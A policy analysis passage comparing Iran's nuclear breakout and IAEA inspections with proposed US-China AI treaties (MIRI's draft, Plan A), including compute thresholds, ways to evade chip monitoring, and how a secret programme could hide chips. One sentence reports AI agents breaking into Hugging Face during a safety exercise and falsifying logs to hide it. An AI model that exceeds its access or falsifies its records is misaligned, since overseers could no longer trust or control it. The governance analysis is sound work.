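The lower-enriched stock also gets too little attention. If all 6,024 kg were at 5 percent, it would be enough for about ten more bombs, though each would take some 19 times the enrichment work of one made from 60 percent uranium. A deal that removed only the 60 percent material would greatly lengthen breakout time for a state with one hidden cascade, but a state with ten could still break out in weeks.

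### Iran's case for keeping inspectors out

In September 2026, Iran's ambassador in Vienna set out the country's legal argument in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026). He invoked Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which deal with obligations that have become impossible to perform and with a fundamental change of circumstances. He argued that nobody can give safe access to sites under attack, and that the IAEA accepted this when it withdrew its own staff. Iran had therefore not suspended its obligations, he said, but was "simply unable to perform them", and the attackers were to blame.

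The Western governments answered that a state cannot suspend a safeguards agreement under any circumstances. They added that the IAEA saw no current technical or nuclear safety reason to stay away from the damaged sites and was ready to return at short notice.

Both sides leave something out. "Nuclear safety" covers radiation and unstable buildings, not missiles, and one of the four governments giving this assurance had bombed the sites and was threatening to do it again. But treaty law sets a demanding standard for impossibility, and Iran's conduct does not fit it well. Iran reported attacks on the Bushehr site on four dates in the spring of 2026, yet it let inspectors in that June and again in September and October. But it refused access to the research reactor and laboratories in Tehran that the 2025 strikes had not damaged. The IAEA also offered to examine the design of the Isfahan plant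 away from the site, for example at an office in Tehran, and asked for written reports on the damaged facilities, which Iran could write despite the damage.

Iran's argument for secrecy is stronger than its claim of impossibility. If Iran told inspectors where its uranium is and the information leaked, an air force could use it to choose targets. Washington has offered US$20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran complained that the money could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi promised in November to protect confidential information, but he cannot guarantee that a site won't be bombed soon after his staff visit it.

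Iran's conditions for inspections now also go beyond safety. In mid-November a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors could return to the damaged sites only after the war had ended permanently and Iran's terms had been met. On 29 November the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

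Najafi also objects to the referral on the grounds that the IAEA has never shown diversion of "one gram". This is true as far as the agency's public findings go, but the board based its finding on undeclared material and poor cooperation, neither of which requires diversion.

### Leaving the treaty

Iran remains a member of the NPT, and Araghchi repeated on 1 November 2026 that it upholds its commitments. But support for leaving has spread, and members of parliament have registered at least ten withdrawal bills. *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026) reports that the hardline Paydari Front called for withdrawal in October, arguing that the recent wars proved Iran needed nuclear weapons for deterrence. A member of the parliament's leadership suggested that Mojtaba Khamenei might revise his father's religious ruling against the bomb.

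Others urge caution. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, of the parliament's national security committee, warned that leaving the treaty would suggest a move towards weapons and let other countries unite against Iran. Russia does not want Iran to leave either, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. It also reported on 23 November that parliament was ready to pass an urgent bill as soon as the leadership decided. Parliament is thus waiting for Khamenei, and the registered bills are better evidence of the political mood than of what he will do.

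Iran could make a serious case for withdrawing under Article X, since a nuclear-weapon state has twice bombed its inspected facilities. Withdrawal would end its safeguards duties after three months, as North Korea intended in 2003. Inspectors would lose less access than they would have in 2024, because they now see only Bushehr. The restored UN resolutions would still forbid enrichment, since they rest on the UN Charter. For now, Iran gains more from threatening to leave than it would from leaving. Leaving would give Washington and Israel a new argument for attack and embarrass the two powers that defend Iran in the Security Council.

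### Whether waiting near the threshold paid

The results look poor for Iran. It spent years and endured heavy sanctions to come within days of producing enough material for a bomb, then lost its main plants, many of its commanders and scientists, and its supreme leader. Iranian officials had threatened to change the country's nuclear doctrine, but two wars later Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said it had not changed. If that is true, the threat was a bluff that failed to deter Israel and the United States.

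The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) concludes that the stockpile and Iran's refusal to account for it brought on the strikes, and that transparency is the surest protection against attack. The stockpile surely helped to cause the first attack, though Israel also had an unusual opportunity because Hezbollah and Iran's air defences were already weakened. The advice about transparency is harder to accept, because inspectors were visiting Iran's facilities almost daily before June 2025 and had verified nearly all of the 60 percent uranium. Iran was certainly hiding things about its past, but the stock it had declared alarmed its enemies most.

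Iranian hardliners conclude from the same events that Iran's mistake was to stop short of a bomb. North Korea built one, and nobody has bombed its reactors since. The comparison somewhat overstates the bomb's deterrent value, because North Korea's artillery could devastate Seoul long before the country had a warhead. Iran would also have had to finish its bomb under surveillance by Israeli intelligence, which had deeply penetrated its programme. Still, a government that expects to be attacked at the threshold anyway has less reason to stay there.

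Waiting left Iran something to bargain with. The United States still wanted the uranium after bombing the sites twice, and the June 2026 memorandum left its fate to be negotiated. In October Iran was considering a Russian offer to take custody of the 60 percent material (Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*), though by 21 November Araghchi was calling its surrender a red line. But closing the Strait of Hormuz, which raised fuel prices worldwide, probably gave Iran more leverage in 2026 than its centrifuges had in a decade.

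The states that attacked Iran did gain from it. In May 2025 Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in under a week, and no known plant in Iran can do so now. Seventeen months after the first strikes, nobody had reported an Iranian nuclear test or a rebuilt enrichment hall, though a sceptic in 2025 could reasonably have expected worse.

Breakout would now take longer, but outsiders would have less warning of it, and the extra time helps only if they notice the start. In early 2025 a breakout at Fordow would have taken days, but inspectors would probably have seen it or been refused entry. Enrichment in a hidden cascade would be slower, but it might finish before outsiders knew the cascade existed.

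Uncertainty about Iran's uranium also makes it easier to go to war again. Trump justified the 2026 attack as necessary to stop an Iranian bomb, although Gabbard reported no Iranian effort to rebuild and, according to NDTV, most experts thought Iran was years from a weapon. Without inspections, no one can disprove a leader who assumes the worst about the missing uranium. IBTimes UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January* reports that Trump has put off his next decision on Iran until January 2027. Unless Iran readmits inspectors, he will make that decision without knowing where the uranium is.

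## AI agreements that set a fixed limit

No international agreement limits the size of the AI systems that companies or governments may train. Some laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, use the amount of computation in training to decide which developers must assess risks and report to the authorities, but those developers may still train models of any size. Limits have only been proposed. One of the most detailed proposals is a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, published in November 2025 and summarised in May 2026. Its statement of purpose follows the NPT and, like the NPT, it leaves a compliance gap.

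### What the United States and China have agreed

Most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so a limit would need both governments. Their presidents met twice in the autumn of 2026 and agreed on much less. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, report that the September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for a line on which the two governments could warn each other of AI incidents. The White House also promised a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.)

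The experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for reporting incidents rather than comprehensive rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) breaking into websites in either country. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

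On 19 November, before meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). Xi called for more coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control (the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed never to launch a major military operation without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That agreement covers the use of AI in war and doesn't restrict training. Earlier that week, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent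 in data centres abroad.

### The rules in MIRI's draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, until researchers know how to do it safely. They think that could take decades. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the ban in Article I is modeled on the first article of the NPT, which forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire nuclear weapons. MIRI's article goes further by also requiring members to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop non-members.

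Inspectors could not look for superintelligence directly, so most of the working rules apply to things they can count. Developers train an AI model by having computers process huge amounts of data and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The draft measures the scale of training in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, and computing capacity in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip made for AI work.

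| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report with code and data, approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, listed techniques only |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping a cluster of up to 16 H100-equivalents | No registration |
| Keeping a larger cluster | Declared and monitored site, registration within 120 days, 14 days' notice before moving chips |
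| Research on stronger general-purpose training methods, decentralised training, or better AI chips | Controlled or banned |

Post-training means further training of a finished model, and the draft counts any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to download. A treaty could not recall those copies, but it could stop people from improving them much, so the post-training limit is a tenth of the main one.

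The main ban would have covered many models that already existed in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art that August, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and about 30 models had passed 10^25, starting with GPT-4. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a margin for better training methods. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. They call their numbers guesses. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent, since it set limits below what navies already had and required its members to scrap dozens of large warships.

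A body modelled partly on the IAEA would run the inspections, and could adjust the thresholds and allow exceptions, for example for medical systems or self-driving cars. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would oversee it and could act only by consensus. The NPT names nobody to rule on breaches of its central promise, whereas MIRI's draft gives that job to the council. But as written, the voting rule would seem to let either of the two countries most able to break the agreement block a finding against itself. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, whose separate checks the draft protects.

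MIRI's draft also avoids the NPT's need to prove a state's purpose, because unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

### What stays lawful, and how fast it could become unlawful

The owner of a large data centre could keep it and its chips, and continue running existing models for customers. Running a finished model (inference) uses the same chips as training one. Factories could continue making AI chips under supervision, though the council could cap annual production to stop a country from stockpiling them.

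How long it would take to break the training ban depends on the number of chips. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format, but in practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 percent of the maximum, each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The largest cluster that needs no registration would then reach the limit in

10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

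and a data centre with 100,000 chips in

10^24 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours.

| Chips | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring starts) | 10^23 FLOP (post-training ban) | 10^24 FLOP (training ban) | 10^26 FLOP (100 times the ban) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 4 weeks | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 9 to 10 months |
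| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 4 weeks |

Scher and colleagues estimate two years for 16 chips because they assume an 8-bit format that runs twice as fast and chips running at half their maximum speed. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. Either way, the small-cluster rule protects the training ban fairly well, since few people would run half a million dollars' worth of chips for years to get a model weaker than ones they can download.

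The cluster limit protects the post-training ban less well. An unregistered cluster could pass 10^23 FLOP in six months, or in about ten weeks on the faster assumptions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the limit might have to fall to eight chips, which would double these times.

Small clusters could also be used together. A hundred of them would contain 1,600 chips, cost about $50 million at 2025 prices, and reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days if the distance between them did not slow training. The draft bans research on decentralised training because of this risk. It also forbids linking the clusters, or splitting up a large one to avoid registration. But each cluster would be lawful until its owner connected it to the others, which makes this the closest thing in the draft to a sneak-out.

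Under MIRI's draft agreement, a large permitted site could commit a violation so quickly that breakout time offers almost no protection. The 2015 Iran agreement capped centrifuges to keep breakout about a year away, but MIRI's draft doesn't limit the number of chips at a declared site. A data centre with 100,000 chips could break the training ban between an inspector's evening visit and the next morning's. Continuous monitoring and fear of the consequences prevent this. Similarly, inspection and trust reassure other governments about Japan's separated plutonium, rather than the time Japan would need to build a bomb.

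The comparison with a bomb's worth of uranium overstates the danger in one respect. Someone who passes 10^24 FLOP has broken a rule but has not built superintelligence, and the drafters chose that limit because they think models below it are safe with current methods. A cheat would probably have to go far beyond the limit, and a run a hundred times larger would take four weeks on 100,000 chips. Others would therefore have days or weeks to act, but nobody knows exactly how long, because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous. Better training methods would shorten that time.

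Existing models could be dangerous too. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running them did not obviously help anyone much towards superintelligence, so their draft concentrates on training. They warn that if a model could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, an agreement would also have to control how people run it, which would require more intrusive checks. In the summer of 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. The incident fell far short of a catastrophe, but it is hard to keep assuming that running existing models is safe.

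### How far chips resemble uranium

In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that superintelligence might eventually need something like the IAEA. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues compared computing power with uranium. They argued that governments can regulate AI through chips because large numbers of them are hard to hide, suppliers can withhold them, their performance is measurable, and few companies can make them. Data and algorithms have none of these advantages, since anyone can copy them.

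The comparison probably understates how easy chips are to control, because chips have so few suppliers. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the manufacturing process used for most AI chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines these plants need, and two or three firms dominate production of the specialized memory. By contrast, many countries mine uranium, and Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all learned to build centrifuges. China is trying to learn to make its own AI chips, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that its domestic industry already produces some notable chips.

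Chips are more like centrifuges than like uranium. Chips and centrifuges are both machines that do a certain amount of work per second, and the same machine can serve a permitted or forbidden purpose. In this analogy, each term in the breakout calculation for Iran has a counterpart in AI, but the counterparts behave differently.

| In the nuclear calculation | In AI | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
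| Centrifuge capacity, in SWU a year | Chip capacity, in FLOP a second | Research can make the same chips go further |
| Work for one significant quantity, about 5,400 SWU | Work for a dangerous model | Nobody knows the number |
| Partly enriched uranium, with much of the work already done | A finished model that more training could improve | Anyone who has the weights can copy them |
| Weapons-grade uranium for one bomb | The weights of a dangerous model | One success supplies any number of copies |

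The lack of an AI equivalent to the significant quantity matters most. The IAEA's figure of 25 kg is rough, but it is based on physics, and a bomb will need about as much uranium in fifty years as it does now. A limit on training compute is based on a judgment about models that nobody has built. If the danger begins at 10^27 FLOP, a ban on training above 10^24 gives up a great deal without making anyone safer. If someone finds a much better training method, the danger may begin below the limit.

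Better methods also weaken any fixed limit. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run at the 10^24 FLOP limit four years from now would match the ability of one that takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP today. Keeping the same protection would require lowering the limit on unregistered clusters from 16 chips to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven.

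This arithmetic is the reason for the draft's limits on research, which are its hardest part to defend. A uranium treaty can leave physics research unrestricted, because no discovery is likely to make 3 kg enough for a weapon that now takes 25. But a chip treaty without limits on algorithm research would become ineffective within a few years, however long its stated term, because better algorithms would let developers train equally capable models with fewer chips.

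Cheating is harder to reconstruct with chips than with uranium because chips can be reused. Uranium that has gone into a bomb is missing from the stock, so inspectors can detect the loss by weighing what remains. Chips that have trained a forbidden model are still in their racks and can go back to serving customers the same day. Chips also keep no trace of past computations comparable to the evidence that uranium and plutonium carry of their history, as North Korea's plutonium did in 1992. If monitoring lapsed for a week, inspectors would have to rely on logs, electricity records and witnesses to find out what had happened, and the operator could have falsified the logs.

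Chips usually last only a few years, whereas any uranium Iran may have hidden will remain usable. A government that hid chips before an agreement began would therefore find them less useful every year, unless it also had a secret supply of new ones.

### How inspectors would check

Scher and colleagues want inspectors to begin by finding the chips. Governments would check suppliers' sales records, interview technicians who build data centres, and require owners to report their clusters. Intelligence agencies would look for buildings and electricity use that didn't match the declarations. Sites with over 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and agencies could probably find sites as small as 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. The registration rule covers clusters above 16, well below the size they expect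 outsiders to detect by themselves, so for the smallest clusters an agreement would depend on each government honestly searching its own territory.

New chips would be easier to track. Inspectors would monitor the factories, as inspectors did at former missile plants under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and follow each chip to a registered site. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

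Finding out what the chips are doing is the harder technical problem. Inspectors might measure a site's power use, heat and network traffic, install tamper-proof cameras, and repeat some of the operator's declared computations to see whether the results match. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than inference does, so restricting a site to slow cables could make large training runs impractical while still letting it serve customers. This difference may not last, because some newer training methods have a model make many attempts at a problem and learn from the best ones, so much of the training work is inference.

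The drafters also hope for devices, not yet ready, that would be built into the chips and could report what a chip is doing, or switch it off, without an inspector on site. Drawing on a 2024 study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, they expect versions that could withstand a capable government to take two to five years to develop. Weaker versions might take months. Adding the devices to existing chips could take another one or two years, if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Scher and colleagues believe that current chips have security flaws that would let owners evade remote monitoring.

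Until better tools exist, the draft relies on people at the site and on a strict default. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. IAEA safeguards have no such rule, so Iran could remove the agency's cameras and go on enriching. With such a rule, the loss of monitoring would itself have been a crisis. Someone would still have to enforce the rule, and it would face an early test at military sites, because the draft allows less intrusive inspection at sensitive facilities.

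The IAEA shows that monitoring on this scale is possible. It inspects over 700 declared facilities and uses some 1,400 cameras, 400 other sensors and 23,000 seals. But its instruments mostly confirm that nuclear material is where it should be, and someone can break MIRI's rules without moving any chips.

To enforce the limits on research, the two leading governments would interview scientists, track changes in their employment, place auditors in some organisations and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because they estimate that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Those estimates apply to the field as it is now, with its enormous computers and published papers. If cheaper methods spread, the relevant group would be closer to the 70,000 or so people who attend the main AI conferences, or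 to the millions with basic technical knowledge. Monitoring researchers looks less likely than any other check in the draft to catch a government that sponsors the research itself.

### Costs, power and feasibility

Scher and colleagues list many of the objections themselves. They accept that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, hurt companies and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. They answer that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is far more than governments accept from any other technology, and that people could keep the models they already have.

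The strength of this argument depends almost entirely on the 10 percent figure. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of researchers at top AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at every task, which means most respondents put the chance lower. Someone who thinks it is one in a thousand might still favour monitoring large training runs, which costs relatively little, but would have trouble justifying a decades-long ban.

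Another objection is that an authoritarian government could abuse its power to locate all the large computers, approve training runs and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a private company might build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. The comparison with ten people works only if somebody would control the system, which MIRI considers unlikely. Only readers who don't share MIRI's fears about losing control would need this argument, and they may prefer ordinary competition law to a worldwide register of chips.

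Like the NPT, the draft treats states unequally. It would give two countries a veto over everyone's AI policy and keep AI chips from states that refuse to join. Members would get access to chips in return, which resembles the bargain over peaceful technology in Article IV of the NPT, but they would hold that access on the council's terms rather than as an "inalienable right". This makes the compliance gap easier to close, but it also makes it harder to persuade countries like India or France to join.

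Scher and colleagues do not claim that governments are ready to sign, though MIRI argues that political will often appears suddenly, for instance after a near miss. They think an American pause alone would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They therefore propose building the agreement in stages. In the first stage, the two countries promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure and begin tracking their own chips. They set up secure channels between officials in the second stage and negotiate training limits only in the third. The incident line announced in September 2026 belongs to the second stage. The two governments have not agreed to track their chips for each other's benefit, and the new American export rules are meant to keep computing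 power from China, which gives Beijing a reason to hide what it has.

Withdrawal would require 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT. During that year the council could act to ensure that the departing state did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence, and the state would have to cooperate. If followed, these rules would prevent a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal, in which it kept everything it had built while it was a member, but a government that had decided to race to superintelligence would have little reason to give notice.

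The drafters also consider the objection that allowing chips to exist makes breakout too fast. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to intervene. The drafters decided against dismantling them because it would destroy the benefits of existing AI, and because they are optimistic that strong verification, backed by a willingness to enforce it, would be enough.

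Iran's case only partly supports that optimism, because inspectors measured its declared uranium well but other governments took months to agree on each response. An AI agreement would need much faster responses. The draft gives a member five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation, and in that time a data centre with 100,000 H100s could do about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP of training, 17 times the limit. The draft would let members act sooner in an emergency, including with cyber or military attacks on the site. Data centres are easier targets than a centrifuge hall inside a mountain, but the two countries with the most to monitor both have nuclear weapons, so neither could attack the other's sites as the United States and Israel attacked Iran's.

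## AI agreements designed around breakout time

Negotiators could set the limits in an AI agreement by working back from the time governments need to respond to a violation, as American negotiators did with Iran in 2015. A data centre can break a fixed training limit within hours, but turning existing models into something catastrophic should take much longer, and an agreement could try to protect that longer time. A proposal that appeared online in September 2026 would protect it directly. In July, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* had set out Plan A, a joint American and Chinese slowdown whose timetable depends partly on how long a secret project would need. In a November preprint, *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models how the time to respond changes while both countries pause.

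### A ceiling set by time

The September proposal would permit an AI model only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would still need two to three years to reach dangerous capability. It counts a model as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or enable a biological attack. The proposal sets the margin at two to three years because forecasts of AI progress are poor and the actual time should be at least one year. On this view, it is better to aim for three years and get one than to aim for one year and get four months.

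The author also thinks that self-improving AI is only one to two years away at current rates, so the ceiling would have to be lower than the best existing models. They suggest destroying the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. That would set everyone back only to the best downloadable models, which the author estimates are six to eight months behind. Adding the two estimates gives a breakout time of 18 to 32 months. Deleting models might therefore fall short of the two-year minimum, in which case limits on chips would have to make up the difference. Chips and models can substitute for each other, much as centrifuges and uranium stocks did in the Iran agreement, so a weaker permitted model with twice as many chips might leave the same breakout time.

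The deletion of a model would be harder to verify than the removal of Iran's uranium, because the developer cannot easily prove that it kept no copy.

The authority running the pause could also lower the ceiling. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority could order developers to delete the best permitted model and go back to the previous one. If someone released the weights of a model above the ceiling, the authority could reduce the number of chips anyone may hold.

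Some adjustment of this kind is necessary, because a fixed limit becomes less effective as methods improve. But each adjustment would take a working product away from companies that had obeyed the rules because somebody else had broken them. A country with weaker models might gain from leaking a method, since its rival would have to delete more. If the authority needed American and Chinese consent, as in MIRI's draft, either country could refuse to give up its best model.

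### Does enrichment speed up too?

According to the proposal, AI progress is harder to contain than enrichment because AI models already help researchers build their successors, whereas uranium does not speed up the production of more uranium. The last fifth of the way to a dangerous model should therefore take less time than the fifth before it.

Centrifuges work at the same rate throughout enrichment, but the time they need to make one bomb's worth of material depends on how enriched the uranium is at the start. A plant that needs 11 months starting from natural uranium needs only four days starting from uranium enriched to 60 percent. Raising the permitted enrichment level by a few percentage points can therefore shorten the warning time by months.

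Breakout time is the work left divided by the speed of doing it. Enriching a stock of uranium reduces the work left. AI progress does too, but it also raises the speed, and new chips raise it further. Gan's equations separate these effects. Their scale runs from 0, for AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going from 0 to 1 at full speed takes 18 months. Over that range, AI becomes able to make research ten times as fast on the same chips. Computing power doubles every six months, but research needs four times as many chips to go twice as fast.

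The table applies those equations to ceilings at different points on the scale. The last column assumes the number of chips has grown as it would in a race.

| Permitted level | Time left with no help from AI and no new chips | Time left with help from AI and no new chips | Time left with help from AI and new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 months | 32 months | 18 months |
| 0.25 | 61 months | 16 months | 7 months |
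| 0.5 | 40 months | 8 months | 3 months |
| 0.75 | 20 months | 3 months | 1 month |

A ceiling halfway up the scale leaves half the time without help from AI and about a quarter with it. That quarter is close to the share of enrichment work left at 3.67 percent. So in both fields, a ceiling can seem far from the danger and still leave little time, though for different reasons. The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and a smaller speed-up would bring the middle columns closer together. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is at 3.67 or 5 percent, but no existing instrument can place a model at 0.25 or 0.5.

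### Plan A and the hidden chips

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents its recommended plan as a year-by-year story. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action. Instead, the United States and China make an agreement in 2029 and gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. They pause in 2035, at about the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040.

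The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text but was not a co-author, explains the verification scheme in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They would then trace existing chips and move them to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors could monitor the other. Alexander reports that the project expects to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. He says a secret programme using the other 1.5 percent would need "somewhere north of a decade" to achieve an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

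For the Iran agreement, American negotiators chose a breakout time and derived limits from it, while Plan A estimates a breakout time and treats it as a deadline. Alexander argues that the two countries should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two, before a hidden project can finish, better chips and methods make a dangerous model possible on a university's computers, or the deal collapses for political reasons, as New START did.

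In its analysis of secret programmes, the project estimates that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it started diverting chips a year before the deal and did it well. That is an 80 percent confidence interval, so Alexander's 1.5 percent is slightly above its upper end. The median estimate of hidden computing power was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. In the version of the story with a secret Chinese programme, the programme has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million and uses around half of them for AI research.

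Alexander also applies the 98.5 percent to China's chips alone, but one percent of the world's chips would be a much larger share of China's. If China owned a tenth of the world's chips, that one percent would equal 10 percent of China's.

The project argues that a secret programme would be slow because computing power drives most progress and the programme would have very little of it. Gan's equations allow a rough check, though the project used a different model. Suppose the 18-month race in those equations starts with all 100 million research chips. A programme with 500,000 chips has 1/200 as many. Speed rises with the square root of the number of chips, so the programme works at about 1/14 of the speed and takes 14 times the 32 months in the table above, or about 37 years. The next table repeats the calculation for larger programmes and adds a case in which better methods leak to them.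 A method that cuts the necessary computation to a third counts as three times as many chips.

| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Share of the world's 200 million | No better methods | Methods cut the necessary computation to a third each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.25 percent | 37 years | 5.6 years |
| 1.5 million | 0.75 percent | 22 years | 4.6 years |
| 3 million | 1.5 percent | 15 years | 4.1 years |

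The claim of more than a decade would hold up well in this model if methods stood still, but all three programmes would finish within six years if methods kept improving at the rate Scher and colleagues use. The result also depends on how many chips the full-speed race needs. If a single company with a fifth of the research chips could do it in 18 months, each time in the third column would fall by more than half, and the largest programme would need about seven years. Starting from weaker models than the equations assume would add time.

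### Holding back methods

For this reason, Plan A tries to slow progress in methods. It lets the two countries add chips instead, because new chips in an audited data centre do not help a hidden programme, whereas a new idea can spread to it. But the plan makes AI research public so that no company or government can keep a breakthrough to itself. Researchers in a hidden programme could therefore read whatever the others published.

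One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that if researchers can communicate freely, they will probably find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and limits on large data centres will then achieve little. The commenter wanted secrecy rules like those for radar and nuclear weapons. The project replied that such rules would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant asked how the deal would survive if both governments knew of a very efficient method and each could use it without the other noticing.

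Publishing a method gives it to anyone running a hidden programme, but restricting it to a few officials still gives it to the two governments most able to hide one. Restriction would at least keep the method from everyone else, and the critic's main aim was to gain time.

The number of hidden chips is easier to test. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, enough for some 430 H100s at about $31,000 each. That is less than a thousandth of the programme in Plan A, though investigators find only part of any smuggling. C4ADS also found restricted chips inside larger contracts that went through companies without the proper credentials, so inspectors could not always identify the final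 owner from sales records.

A programme of 500,000 chips would be hard to hide for long. If they were H100s, the chips alone would draw about 350 megawatts. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, so China would need either more than 50 smaller sites or one very well concealed site. In the story, the secret programme is at a hydroelectric dam. According to the project, other governments would very likely detect it, and by 2040 better tools, including reliable lie detectors, would make them confident that no such programme exists.

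Plan A also deals with what happens if the agreement collapses. Each side would build new data centres where the other could destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. Alternatively, each might hold a switch that disables the other's chips. Neither side could then leave the deal and keep the computers it had gained under it. A threat to destroy data centres abroad would also be more credible than a threat to bomb a nuclear power's own territory. Both governments would have to agree to this arrangement, and few governments have ever deliberately placed their most valuable industrial equipment within a rival's reach.

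### How a lawful pause shortens the response window

Besides running a hidden programme, a country could break the agreement by using its declared chips. Gan's model shows why the time to respond would shrink even if everyone had obeyed the rules until then.

The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning that it learns from what the leader has already done. If the leader stops, the follower needs a certain time to draw level, which Gan calls the catch-up time. With research at a constant speed it is

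T = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δ × G ÷ a

G is the gap between the two countries, a is the distance the follower covers each month through its own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. The ratio u compares progress from diffusion with progress from the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops.

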